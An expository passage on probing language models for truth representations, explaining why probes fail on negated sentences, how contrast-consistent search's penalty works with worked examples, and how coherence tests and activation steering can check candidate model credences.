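The probes that failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences were based on the work of Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023). Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". Probes trained on such data could fail on negated sentences even if the model represents truth perfectly. Suppose the model's activations contain two quantities, t and a. The first, t, is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second, a, is +1 if the sentence would be true without any "not" and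 −1 if it would be false. For sentences that contain no "not", t and a are equal, so a probe that reads their average is always right. For negated sentences, t and a have opposite signs, so their average is always 0 and the probe's accuracy would be about 50 per cent, in the middle of the range that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

So a probe's failure under negation can come from the probe itself. However, training on other negated sentences should have helped these probes tell t from a, and it didn't. Perhaps these models had no such t, or had one that this kind of probe could not easily find. The experiments are also several years old and used models much weaker than current ones.

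Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) took another approach, *contrast-consistent search*, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It trains a probe without telling it which sentences are true. For each question the researchers form two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". If the probe gives these q and r, its penalty is

(q + r − 1)² + (the smaller of q and r)².

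The first term penalizes violations of the complement rule. Without the second term, a probe could reduce its penalty to zero by assigning 0.5 to everything. The total penalty is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 for a pair of 0.7 and 0.6, 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0 for a pair of 1 and 0.

Because the training directly rewards the complement rule, a probe that satisfies the rule on the training pairs is no evidence that the model has coherent credences. The probe is more like a readout that divides two numbers by their sum so that they add up to 1. The penalty is also zero if the probe tracks any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Herrmann and Levinstein give the examples of being true in some other possible world and being what most Westerners believe, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument. Levinstein and Herrmann also found the method fragile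 when they tested it on negated rewordings.

Rules that the training did not reward are a better test. The penalty doesn't cover conjunctions, so it would be informative if the probe's number for A equalled the sum of its numbers for "A and B" and "A and not-B" on new sentences. But a probe that tracked truth in another possible world would also pass this test, because the laws of logic hold there too. Coherence tests can therefore count against a candidate for the model's credences, but can't show that we have found them.

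That also requires knowing whether the model uses the representation. Researchers can investigate this by changing activations and watching the output. Suppose they strengthen a candidate signal for "the bridge opened before 1900" in both sessions. If the probability of "yes" rises for the claim and falls for its negation, both answers depend on that signal, and at least some of the excess over 1 may arise later in the computation. If only the answer to the plain question changes, the model is using something else to answer the negated one, so the 0.7 and the 0.6 don't express the same opinion.
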